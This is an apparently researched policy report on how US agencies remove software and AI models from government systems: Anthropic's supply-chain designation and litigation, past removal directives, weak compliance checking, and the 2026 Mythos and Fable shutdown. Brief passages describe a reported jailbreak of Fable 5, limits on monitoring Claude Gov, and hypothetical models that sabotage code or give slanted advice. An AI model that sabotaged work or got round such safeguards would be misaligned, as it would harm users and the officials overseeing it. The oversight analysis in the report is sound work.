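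Turner raised the harder problem that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code originally from Anthropic. Such code could run without contacting a model. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over products that included work done with Anthropic's help, and had no clear guidance on the rules. If a programmer had used Claude to write part of a logistics program and then cancelled the subscription, the company might still not know whether it could truthfully certify that the program was free of Anthropic's products.

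How much officials should worry about code the product has already written depends on why they want the product removed. If they fear that Anthropic might tamper with a future model, Claude's old code is a small concern. But if they were recalling a model because it had been inserting faults into code, its old code might be the first thing to check.

### What the courts allowed

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One, in California, challenged the President's order and the designation under the military's own supply-chain statute. The other challenged the designation under the 2018 supply-chain law and was filed in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review designations under that law.

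Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped agencies from acting on the President's order or on one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That designation therefore remained in force while the wider government ban stayed blocked, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

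Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, by coincidence the day the original six months ended. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and rejected the government's argument that the case was about a contract term and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing in public. She also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond before penalising it, that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, and that nothing in the Pentagon's records showed which milder measures it had considered.

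Lin found for the government on Anthropic's claim that the President lacked the power to order its product off government systems, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. She might therefore allow a future order if officials recorded their evidence first, gave the company a hearing and limited the order to government work. In an emergency, they might have to shorten the hearing or hold it after the order. Lin noted that the government had shown no urgency in this case that would justify skipping it.

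The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, day 210. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. He took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

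The judges in Washington reviewed only the Pentagon's designation, so their decision did not by itself lift Lin's injunction against the President's order to civilian agencies. It gave the Pentagon a firm legal basis for a removal that was already nearly done. The majority accepted a supplier's openly stated limits as a supply-chain risk. On that reading, officials might also be able to use the 2018 law against a model that behaves unpredictably but has not been sabotaged, though the court was not asked to decide that.

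Both disputes have continued. The government appealed the March injunction, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). They argued that the Pentagon had announced the punishment on social media before taking any formal step, and that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending in mid-November.

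In July, Breaking Defense warned that a government defeat in court could force defence agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal. A win for Anthropic at the rehearing might let contractors use Claude on defence work again. It probably would not bring Claude back to the Pentagon's own systems, because the department could still choose other suppliers and had by then spent seven months moving to them.

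## Did classified national security systems follow the same path?

Classified systems followed a separate path for Kaspersky and Orion, because Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security no power over classified systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies handled those removals themselves and published much less about the results. President Trump's order against Claude covered classified systems but gave the Pentagon more time. During that removal, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, reportedly started using a new Anthropic model.

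### Which systems DHS cannot reach

Under the US Code, national security systems include both classified systems and unclassified ones used for weapons, military command or intelligence, or for other work critical to a military or intelligence mission. A computer inside a missile therefore qualifies even if it is unclassified. Congress excluded routine business software from the mission-critical category, so an unclassified payroll system normally doesn't qualify.

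Civilian departments have national security systems too, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) describes them as important to many military and intelligence missions. A diplomat could have two computers on one desk, and DHS could order a program removed from the unclassified one but not the classified one.

Congress also exempted from DHS's authority some other Defense Department and intelligence systems, those holding information whose theft, alteration or loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the organisation's mission. Read literally, the statute leaves DHS some authority over military systems whose information is less critical.

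CISA did not try to use that authority against Orion. Its emergency directive excluded national security systems and all "systems operated by the Department of Defense or the Intelligence Community". DHS issued the Kaspersky directive under a section of the US Code that excludes these systems, but its summary in the Federal Register could be misread as including the Pentagon, because it addressed the directive to "all Federal, executive branch departments and agencies". Essye Miller, then the Pentagon's deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity, confirmed to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the directive did not apply to national security systems or to "certain systems operated by the DoD".

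Congress had delegated the budget office's authority over the excluded military systems to the Secretary of Defense, and over the excluded intelligence systems to the Director of National Intelligence. Within the military, Joint Force Headquarters-Department of Defense Information Network, a part of US Cyber Command, issued orders about networks. The head of each civilian agency was responsible for that agency's classified systems. In 2017, removing one product from every national security system could therefore require several orders from different officials.

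### The Pentagon's search for Kaspersky

The military acted against Kaspersky 41 days before DHS did. On 3 August 2017, Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN issued Task Order 17-0207, titled "Kaspersky Activity". Miller told the House committee that the order was meant to reduce the threat from adversaries who might exploit Kaspersky products on military networks. Her written statement does not give the order's deadlines or required steps.

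Officials' later accounts are hard to reconcile. In October, Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokeswoman, promised to "follow the intent of the directive" but would not say whether Kaspersky was running on any military system or ever had been, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Scrubbing Kaspersky Software from Its Networks* (2017). Kenneth Rapuano, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators the same month that officials had "instructed the removal of Kaspersky from all DOD information systems". On 14 November, Miller testified that the department had searched its systems and found none of the listed products.

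Rapuano and Miller could both have been right. Officials may have ordered removal as a precaution and then found nothing to remove, or staff may have found some copies after August and deleted them before Miller testified. In the second case, the military finished within 103 days of its own order.

Miller gave some reasons to expect few copies of Kaspersky. The department had licences for McAfee and Symantec antivirus software, which also covered its staff's home computers. Kaspersky was not on its list of approved products, and the federal procurement database showed no contract for it. But NASA also had no record of buying Kaspersky and still found copies. Defense One found that the department had paid for Kaspersky on 150 computers at the US embassy in Cairo in late 2014, though it was unclear whether anyone had installed it on military machines.

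Miller's assurance also covered only "the listed Kaspersky products", meaning those in the DHS directive, which left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' equipment. This gap could explain why Expanse detected Kaspersky on two military networks in 2019, after section 1634 had banned such code.

Intelligence officials said that Kaspersky was not running on any of their systems. Neither they nor the Pentagon published compliance figures to support their statements. Miller did not tell the committee how the military had searched or how many machines it had covered. Civilian agencies had to explain their search methods to DHS. There is no military figure to compare with the 208 days that civilian agencies took.

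### Orion on military networks

On Monday 14 December 2020, while civilian agencies were disconnecting Orion, the Pentagon declined to say whether the intruders had reached its systems. SolarWinds listed all five military services, the Pentagon and the NSA among Orion's customers, according to Marine Corps Times' *Reported Russian hack of US systems has implications for DoD network security* (2020). AFCEA's *DISA and JFHQ-DODIN's Orchestrated Response to SolarWinds* (2021) describes how Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN again led the military's response. Edwards (2020) reports in *DoD Looks Into Networks for Signs of Breach Amid SolarWinds Orion Compromise* that by the end of that week there was no sign of a breach on the department's classified or unclassified networks.

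Four months later, in April 2021, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, David McKeown, told senators that the department had 1,500 copies of Orion and that 560 of them "did have the back door". Staff had checked "all of our sensors" and found no sign that the intruders had used the back door, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Not Compromised by SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Hacks, Official Says* (2021). In a few cases the department also sent teams to hunt for intruders.

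In the civilian account of Orion, Wales gave CISA's 72-hour figure but no count of agencies, while in the military account McKeown gave a count of copies but no time. The written statement he and two colleagues submitted to the same hearing (McKeown, Joyce and Chase, 2021, in *Future Cybersecurity Architectures*) does not give the date by which staff had disconnected the 560 copies or show whether they disconnected all of them.

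The New York Times had reported that the intruders got into the Pentagon, but McKeown denied it when a senator asked him. Cyber Command's executive director also said there was no evidence of a compromise, according to The Record's *Cyber Command*. Both statements are plausible, since the intruders followed up on only a small fraction of the customers who received the tampered file. Still, the Pentagon was an obvious target for Russian intelligence, and the lack of evidence is reassuring only if the search was thorough. McKeown and colleagues acknowledged that the defences at the edge of the military's network blocked known methods of attack, which would not have helped against a new one.

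The military's response also did not cover all of its contractors. In May 2021, a Pentagon official told senators that 37 defence contractors had reported being exposed to the SolarWinds intrusion, according to Nextgov's *37 Defense Industrial Base Companies Affected by SolarWinds Intrusion* (2021). That number includes only companies that knew they were exposed and chose to report it.

The most detailed check, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022), is mostly secret. The office completed it in September 2022 and classified it, though a redacted copy is public. The secrecy is understandable, because a list of slow or careless military units would help an attacker. The same office later published an unclassified report on a similar subject, *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure*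 (2025), which examined whether parts of the department had followed its rules when dealing with flaws in two network-access products.

### The NSA director's power to order removal

President Biden narrowed the gap on 19 January 2022, 402 days after the Orion directive. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) let the NSA's director send any agency head an emergency directive to take "any lawful action" on a national security system, the same phrase Congress had used for DHS's emergency power. The director could also issue binding operational directives, in coordination with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Both kinds of directive covered the military and intelligence systems that Congress had excluded from DHS's authority, along with systems that contractors ran for an agency.

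The White House memorandum also connected the two sets of orders by requiring DHS and the NSA to set up procedures for sharing new directives with each other immediately. The agency receiving a directive then had seven days to tell the President's national security adviser whether it would adopt the same requirements, why, and by when. If this rule had existed in December 2020, the NSA would have had to decide within about a week whether to adopt DHS's order on Orion. It could still have declined, but it would have had to explain why to the White House.

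President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026. Its replacement, NSPM-12, lets the NSA's director keep issuing emergency directives but moves the authority to issue slower binding directives to the Committee on National Security Systems. A member of the White House's National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Its members are the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government as a whole, plus the NSA's deputy for these systems. The White House gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the NSA's existing binding directives to keep.

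In an emergency, one official can still order an AI model off every national security system. A slower removal, like the one for Kaspersky, would have to go through the committee. NSPM-12's rules on directives do not repeat the seven-day deadline for considering a DHS order, and CISA's director can only recommend an adviser to the committee, so civilian and classified orders could differ again. The federal chief information officer might prevent that, since that official sits on the committee and helps oversee civilian agencies' national security systems.

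NSPM-12 could also give a reluctant agency grounds to object. Measures that implement it must not "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities. It also gives nobody authority to interfere with the methods needed for intelligence collection or covert action. An agency that used a model to sort intercepted messages could cite both limits against an order to switch the model off. The NSA's director could reply that an unreliable model was itself impeding the work, and it is not obvious which argument would win.

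Both presidents also tied these powers to information security, so using them to issue an order against a model that gave slanted advice might be as awkward as using DHS's powers.

### Three officials and the Acronis order

The 2018 supply-chain law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence each order removals from the systems they oversee. The Secretary of Defense's orders can also cover most national security systems at civilian agencies. The Director's orders can cover sensitive compartmented information systems, which hold intelligence that even people with a top-secret clearance need separate approval to see. The US Code requires agency heads to comply with these orders.

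The Director of National Intelligence alone issued the first public order, against Acronis. The official entry bars intelligence agencies from buying anything from the company or its affiliates (reproduced in Crowell & Moring, *Off the (Supply) Chain*, 2025). It also requires their products to be removed from intelligence agencies' systems and sensitive compartmented information systems.

Sources disagree on the date of the order. The law firm Crowell & Moring dates it to 18 September 2025. *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025), from the law firm Wiley, dates it to 15 September, the day the entry appeared on the government's contracting website. Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out that the entry lists 11 July as the "active date", 66 days before it was posted. If the intelligence agencies knew about the order in July, they knew about two months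 before any contractor that learned of it from the website.

The order soon affected civilian buyers too. By 18 September, the General Services Administration (GSA) had taken Acronis products off its online store and was preparing to remove them from the catalogue of government-wide contracts. Wiley reported that GSA also told contractors in the catalogue to make sure they were not using Acronis in their work under those contracts. Civilian agencies could keep their existing copies, but buying more became harder.

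The government did not publish its reasons. The entry refers to a notice sent to Acronis and directs readers to a page on JWICS, a top-secret network, for more information. A contractor without access to that network would know what to remove but not why. That may be enough when the remedy is to uninstall a program, but if a model had been putting a particular kind of error into its work, contractors would need to know about the error to look for it.

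Contractors that found Acronis products had three business days to tell the government and ten more to report what they had done about it. The entry lists its termination date as "Indefinite", sets no deadline for finishing the removal, and gives no compliance figures.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

These divisions of authority did not limit the order against Claude, because the President addressed it to every agency himself. Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that the six-month phase-out included classified settings.

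The NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in June 2026, more than three months after the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The President had just issued another memorandum, NSPM-11, telling national security agencies to end contracts with any company that tried to restrict how the government used its AI. He allowed limited waivers for pressing needs, and Breaking Defense gave the NSA's use of Mythos as an example.

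The waiver doesn't explain how the NSA started using Mythos, because news reports date its first use to April. By then, Lin's injunction had blocked the President's order but not the Pentagon's own removal. Davies's March memo allowed exemptions, so the NSA may have received one. It may also have argued that the Pentagon's phase-out didn't cover Mythos because it was a new product.

Anthropic could reasonably cite the NSA's reported use of Mythos as evidence that officials did not really think its products were dangerous. The government could answer that it objected to a supplier limiting military operations, and that using Mythos for cyber defence need not involve either of Anthropic's two limits. The NSA is also better placed than most agencies to test a product it distrusts. The public evidence of this use consists of news reports, which don't show how widely the agency used the model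 or on which networks.

The NSA's use of Mythos makes it harder to say whether the Pentagon finished removing Anthropic's products. The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using them. Either the NSA had stopped too, or the report did not cover an agency with special permission. In the second case, the military could truthfully report a completed removal while one of its most secretive agencies was still using the product.

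If Mythos ever had to be recalled, the NSA's director would have a conflict of interest. The director would decide whether to issue an emergency directive for national security systems while running an agency that used the model. The director would probably understand the danger better than most officials, but would also have a reason to delay the directive. The President or the Secretary of Defense could intervene.

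### The five cases compared

The table adds the two remaining cases, TikTok and DeepSeek. Unlike DHS's powers, the TikTok law does not exclude national security systems, but it has an exception for "national security interests and activities".

| Product | Instrument for civilian systems | Instrument for classified and other national security systems | Public evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
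| Kaspersky | DHS binding operational directive, September 2017 | Military task order, August 2017 | Civilian: all agencies had reported by day 208. Military: testimony that a search found no listed products. Intelligence: officials' statement that they had none. No compliance figures for the last two |
| SolarWinds Orion | CISA emergency directive, December 2020 | Military response led by Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN | Civilian: testimony that every agency reporting an affected version disconnected it within 72 hours. Military: a count of 560 affected copies, with no removal date in the written testimony; an audit is public only in redacted form |
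| TikTok | Act of Congress and budget office memo, with removal due by March 2023 | The same Act, with an exception for national security | Civilian: audits of one agency, the IRS, which found gaps. Classified: no compliance figures; intelligence activities did not have to report their exceptions |
| DeepSeek | No government-wide order; some agencies issued their own bans | Two sections of the defence act of December 2025 | Civilian: no common deadline to measure against. Classified: deadlines for issuing orders and rules, but no compliance figures |
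| Claude | President's order, February 2026 | The same order, with six months for the Pentagon, followed by Pentagon memos | Civilian: agencies' announcements, and a court record that Treasury had removed the models. Pentagon: an official's estimate of "about 90%" in September and a news report in October that use had stopped, despite the NSA's reported use of Mythos earlier in the year |

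## Who checked that the software was gone?

Agencies mostly checked their own work. The government-wide figures for Kaspersky and Orion came from agencies' reports, and inspectors tested devices for TikTok at only one agency. In 2025, CISA examined agencies' reports on Cisco firewalls and found devices marked as fixed that attackers could still break into.

### What each kind of check can see

CISA can scan government systems from outside, but scanning would have missed most copies of Kaspersky and Orion. The automated scans probe machines that are reachable from the internet, and CISA sends each agency a weekly report of the flaws it finds. These scans would not detect an antivirus program on a laptop behind the agency's firewall.

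Even the scans depend partly on what agencies report. A June 2026 directive requires agencies to confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names they expose (CISA, 2026). If an agency forgets to list an address, CISA may not know to scan it.

Finding a product inside a network requires tools that run there. After GAO criticised its checking in 2020, DHS proposed using two existing programmes, according to FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020). One of them, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, gives agencies tools that catalogue the devices and software on their own networks. Those tools could find Kaspersky's antivirus on a laptop they covered, but would be much less likely to find Kaspersky code inside a sealed firewall. The other programme, CyberStat, consists of meetings at which officials review an agency's security, so it depends on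 the information the agency provides.

Inspectors general can enter an agency and test its devices, as the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) did at the IRS. But they usually arrive late and can test only a sample.

### What GAO found in 2020

GAO reviewed the five binding operational directives that still had requirements in force in December 2018. It randomly sampled 12 agencies from the larger spenders among the 99 whose compliance CISA tracked. DHS had used scans to check agencies' work on two of the directives, but for the other three, including the Kaspersky directive, it relied on what agencies told it.

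| Directive | How DHS checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws in internet-facing systems (2015) | Scans | Agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws within 30 days, over four years |
| Vulnerable network devices (2016) | Agencies' reports | Agencies reported finishing by October 2018, almost two years late |
| Kaspersky (2017) | Agencies' reports | All agencies had reported by April 2018 that they had no products or had removed them |
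| Email and web security (2017) | Scans | Six of 83 agencies had met every requirement at the one-year deadline |
| High-value systems (2018) | Agencies' reports on weaknesses that assessors had found | 160 of 196 serious weaknesses were still open after 30 days |

Agencies did well on the first of these directives, and DHS could confirm it. Before 2015, they had no deadline for fixing critical flaws. Under the 30-day rule, they fixed 58% of the flaws DHS's scans detected on time in the first year and 87% in the second, which ended in May 2017. The median time to fix a flaw fell from 16 days to six. The 87% is a share of flaws, not of fully compliant agencies, and neither percentage includes flaws the scans could not detect.

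The rate then fell to 85%, and to 61% in the year to May 2019. DHS blamed the drop to 61% on a 35-day government shutdown, when many of the people who fix flaws were furloughed. Recalling an AI model during a shutdown would run into the same staff shortage.

The scans showed that only 7% of agencies had met every email and web security requirement after a year. By May 2019 three more had done so, but three others had fallen out of compliance, so the total did not change. This is far below the complete success that agencies themselves reported in removing Kaspersky software, which suggests that self-reports may be unreliable.

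Part of the contrast comes from differences between the tasks, though. An agency could fail the email and web directive because of one neglected website, and one of the agencies in GAO's sample had 2,848 web hosts. More than 50 agencies also used email suppliers that would not let them switch off an outdated form of encryption. Compliance with each individual requirement was between 83% and 99%.

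The directive on network devices is stronger evidence against relying on self-reports. Five of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed reported finishing within the 45 days allowed, and another five finished later under plans they had sent to DHS. The other two could not show that they had done the work. DHS still reported that every agency had finished. The two agencies may have fixed their devices and kept poor records, but DHS had not checked, so it could not have known whether they had done the work.

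Agencies were more candid about their high-value systems, where they admitted missing most of the 30-day deadlines. DHS-led assessors had given each agency a list of the weaknesses they found, so an agency could hardly report that it had none. With Kaspersky, the agency had to find the software before it could report it. But in the 2019 fiscal year, DHS completed only 73 of the 142 assessments it needed to do, which the programme's manager blamed on a lack of resources.

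CISA officials gave GAO similar reasons for not checking the other reports. CISA had no automated way to look inside agencies' networks and too few people to do it by hand. GAO accepted that CISA could not verify everything and recommended that it verify a selection chosen by risk.

DHS agreed with the recommendation. In April 2021 CISA added a risk-based approach to its written procedure for directives, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. Under the new procedure, CISA is to validate selected actions "as appropriate" and decide early what data it will need. GAO's explanation cites the revised procedure but no checks made under it, so CISA's later emergency directives are a better test of whether it validates actions in practice.

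### Ivanti, 2024

On 31 January 2024, CISA gave civilian agencies until 11:59 p.m. on 2 February to disconnect two Ivanti software products. One let staff reach an agency's network from outside, and the other controlled which devices could join it. Intruders were using flaws in both to steal passwords and move deeper into networks. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* required agencies to report their progress on a CISA template by 5 February.

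On 9 February, CISA issued a second instruction, *Supplemental Direction V2*, which ordered any agency that had not yet disconnected the products to "do so immediately". A week after the deadline, CISA either knew that some agencies had missed it or could not rule that out.

Around 15 agencies used Ivanti's products, according to MeriTalk. Chris DeRusha, then the federal government's chief information security officer, said that one "huge agency" had moved 100,000 people to a replacement in five days. He was speaking at an event run by Zscaler, which sells such replacements, and did not name the agency. If the five days began with the order of 31 January, the move ended after the deadline, but the agency may have started earlier or unplugged the old product first. The story is plausible evidence that an agency can replace a widely used product in days if its leaders accept some disruption.

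Agencies also had trouble telling whether a device was clean. Ivanti offered a tool that looked for altered files, but CISA warned that some intruders had hidden the signs of their activity well enough to make the tool less useful. On 9 February, CISA added that malware might survive even a factory reset.

CISA's orders did not apply to the military, which issued nine of its own between 9 January and 26 February. The DoD Office of Inspector General audited how five parts of the military network had responded and found that they had generally complied. It described one exception, though much of the account is redacted. Officials reported that they had no Ivanti devices of the main type before they had formally passed the orders to an organisation that was using some. Staff there had heard about the orders but overlooked the devices because their inventory listed them under another company's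 name, Juniper.

Once headquarters learned of the devices, it let the organisation keep them temporarily on condition that certain precautions were taken. The organisation did not take all of them, and neither headquarters nor the officials in between had a process for checking whether it had. The inspector general recommended that future orders list every current, previous and alternative name of a product. Such a list would matter for an AI model too, since suppliers often sell models under their own brands.

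### Cisco, 2025

CISA asked for harder evidence on 25 September 2025, when it ordered agencies to find all their Cisco ASA and Firepower devices, mostly firewalls, because an advanced group of attackers was breaking into them. By the end of the following day, agencies had to copy the memory of every internet-facing ASA hardware device and upload the copies to CISA. If a copy showed signs of a break-in, the agency had to disconnect the device but leave it switched on. The order, *ED 25-03*, also required a full inventory by 2 October, with a record of what the agency had done to each device.

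CISA could check the memory copies for intruders itself, but for the software updates it relied on what agencies entered in the template. The Record reported that on 12 November, 48 days after the order, CISA said it had found devices "marked as 'patched'" that were running a version still vulnerable to the attack. CISA was also tracking attackers who were exploiting those versions inside civilian agencies. The same day, it published *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) to help agencies correct the problem.

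The agencies had probably reported in good faith after installing what turned out to be the wrong update. CISA caught the mistake by analysing the agencies' own data, so the template must have asked for enough detail to show which version each device was running. A form that only asked agencies to confirm they had finished would not have revealed the mistake.

Installing the right update did not always keep attackers out either. In April 2026, seven months after the order, CISA warned that malware called FIRESTARTER could survive an update and a reboot, which let attackers return to a device without using the original flaws. According to SecurityWeek, agencies had until 24 April to check a wider range of Cisco devices and until 30 April to hard-reset them.

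Agencies had even less evidence about devices in the cloud. As with Orion, they had to find out whether their outside hosts had complied. FedRAMP (2025) told them to assume that if a cloud provider had not responded, it was unaffected. This spared officials from following up with every provider. DHS had been stricter about Kaspersky, requiring agencies to report even if they found nothing.

### What CISA changed in 2026

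CISA closed the Orion directive and nine others in January 2026 after concluding that agencies had either done the work or would do it under a standing directive on flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*.

CISA replaced that standing directive on 10 June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies now get three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and they must check whether an intruder got in first. That check would help in cases like Orion and Cisco, where intruders could remain after the fix. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines in every case. The directive does not bind contractors directly, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, so agencies have to apply the requirements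 to them through their contracts.

It isn't clear how much of this CISA can check. Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), asked who would make sure that agencies assessed their risks properly instead of ticking a box, given deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the agency was still rebuilding after those cuts and had given itself a year to review its services.

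### How officials could check for an AI model

An official looking for an AI model would probably start with civilian agencies' inventories of their AI uses. A December 2020 executive order established these inventories but excluded AI in national security systems and AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. Agencies had the most trouble finding Kaspersky where it was embedded in other products, so the inventories are weakest for the kind of use that officials would most need help finding.

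The inventories have also been unreliable for the uses they do cover. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about each use, while the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as omitting a project's stage. Agencies may well have improved since then, but an inventory organised by use can still list a tool that summarises letters from the public without naming the model behind it, and one compiled yearly will miss anything staff have adopted since it was last compiled.

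Network logs are more current than inventories. They record which outside servers an agency's computers contacted, so they can reveal staff using a developer's website that no inventory mentions. CISA has started to gather some logs centrally. In a 2026 update to an order about another Cisco product, CISA told affected agencies to report on what they had done to supply logs to its Cloud Logging Aggregation Warehouse. If CISA held such logs from every agency, it could search for a model's address without waiting for each agency to look. CISA would still miss a model running inside an agency's own network. Traffic to a large cloud company would be hard to interpret, because the same company may host several models and many other services.

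The best evidence would usually be the records kept by whoever runs the model. A server can log each request's time, the account that sent it and the model version that handled it. If an agency says it stopped using the model on Tuesday but its account sent requests on Thursday, something is still connected. For a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company holds these records, so the government would need the holder's cooperation. For a delivered model, the customer or contractor holds them. A contractor might send every customer's requests through a single account, and the log would then show that the contractor was using the model but not which agencies depended on it.

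Software component lists, often called software bills of materials, cover part of what the logs miss. They name the pieces of code in a product, and a supplier could also list any model weights that come with it. A program that only sends questions to a model hosted elsewhere has no weights to list, but it may contain the model developer's small library for connecting to it, which an official could search for.

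Officials could also search disks for the weights themselves. For Orion, CISA gave agencies a digital fingerprint of the tampered file, and the same method would identify an exact copy of a model. It would miss a copy that someone had compressed or trained further, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint.

None of these checks would be enough alone, but officials could compare their results with little effort. CISA could ask each agency for the model's name and version, the accounts that used it and the time of the last request, then match the answers against the supplier's records. It found the faulty Cisco reports through similar desk work, without visiting any agency's server room.

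## Can the developer switch a model off faster than agencies can remove it?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, faster than the documented time for any removal order. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its newest models for every customer the same evening the Commerce Department restricted them. It could not have switched off the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks, because it had no access to them. A week before the shutdown, President Trump had told national security agencies to ensure that no supplier could switch off an AI system they depended on without the government's approval.

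### Two models switched off in an evening

The two models were Mythos 5, which has powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5, which Anthropic built on Mythos and released to the public with safeguards meant to block those abilities. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees.

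Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everybody. It did not explain why it couldn't exclude only foreigners, but a developer usually knows which company holds an account, not the citizenship of each employee who uses it. At 12:25 a.m., Fortune reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) that Anthropic had disabled both models late on Friday. The shutdown therefore took about seven hours at most, including the time Anthropic spent deciding what to do.

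| Date in 2026 | Time since the directive | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | 0 | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 12 June, late evening | Less than 7 hours | Anthropic disables both models for every customer |
| 26 June | 14 days | The Commerce Department lets Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" |
| 30 June, evening | 18 days | The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 |
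| 1 July | 19 days | Customers get Fable 5 back |

The government published little about its reasons. According to 9to5Mac, an administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

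Anthropic understood the problem to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it said officials had described only verbally. According to the company, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company said no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new models.

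The government could answer that it had to act before anyone found a broader jailbreak. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued, in a post that Jeremy Kahn quoted, that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again.

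Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back on different terms. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that public access to Fable 5 had returned. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to add more, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. In Fortune (2026), Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass described the two weeks of talks as work to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

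This was a recall in the ordinary sense, though officials feared that people would misuse the models, not that the models were misaligned. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but carried it out in an evening. So a government may not need the developer to agree that there is a problem in order to recall a hosted model, provided the developer obeys the law.

Anthropic did not mention government systems in its statement, so it is unclear whether any US agency's deployment kept running. Anthropic described the directive as aimed at foreign nationals, so a classified network open only to Americans might have been exempt. The National Security Agency had reportedly been using a Mythos model since April. If that model predated Mythos 5, the directive did not cover it, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

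Allied governments lost access. Just Security reported that many had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

### Why a delivered model keeps running

When the developer of a hosted model stops serving it, everyone loses access at once, and agencies don't have to find it first. The shutdown also cuts off embedded uses that an agency doesn't know about, which the agency may discover only when a contractor's product stops working.

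Switching off a model that runs on a cloud company's servers may take an extra step. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, customers could use it first on Anthropic's own platforms, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. An urgent shutdown might depend on how quickly each cloud company acted, unless the developer could cut off access there itself.

The Pentagon's Claude was a delivered model. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic told the appeals court that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model, and that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". It described a deployed model as "static", which means that the model, including any fault in it, stays the same until someone replaces it.

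Anthropic would also have trouble noticing a fault in Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. The company would be more likely to discover a problem through its own tests or other customers, and would then have to warn the Pentagon.

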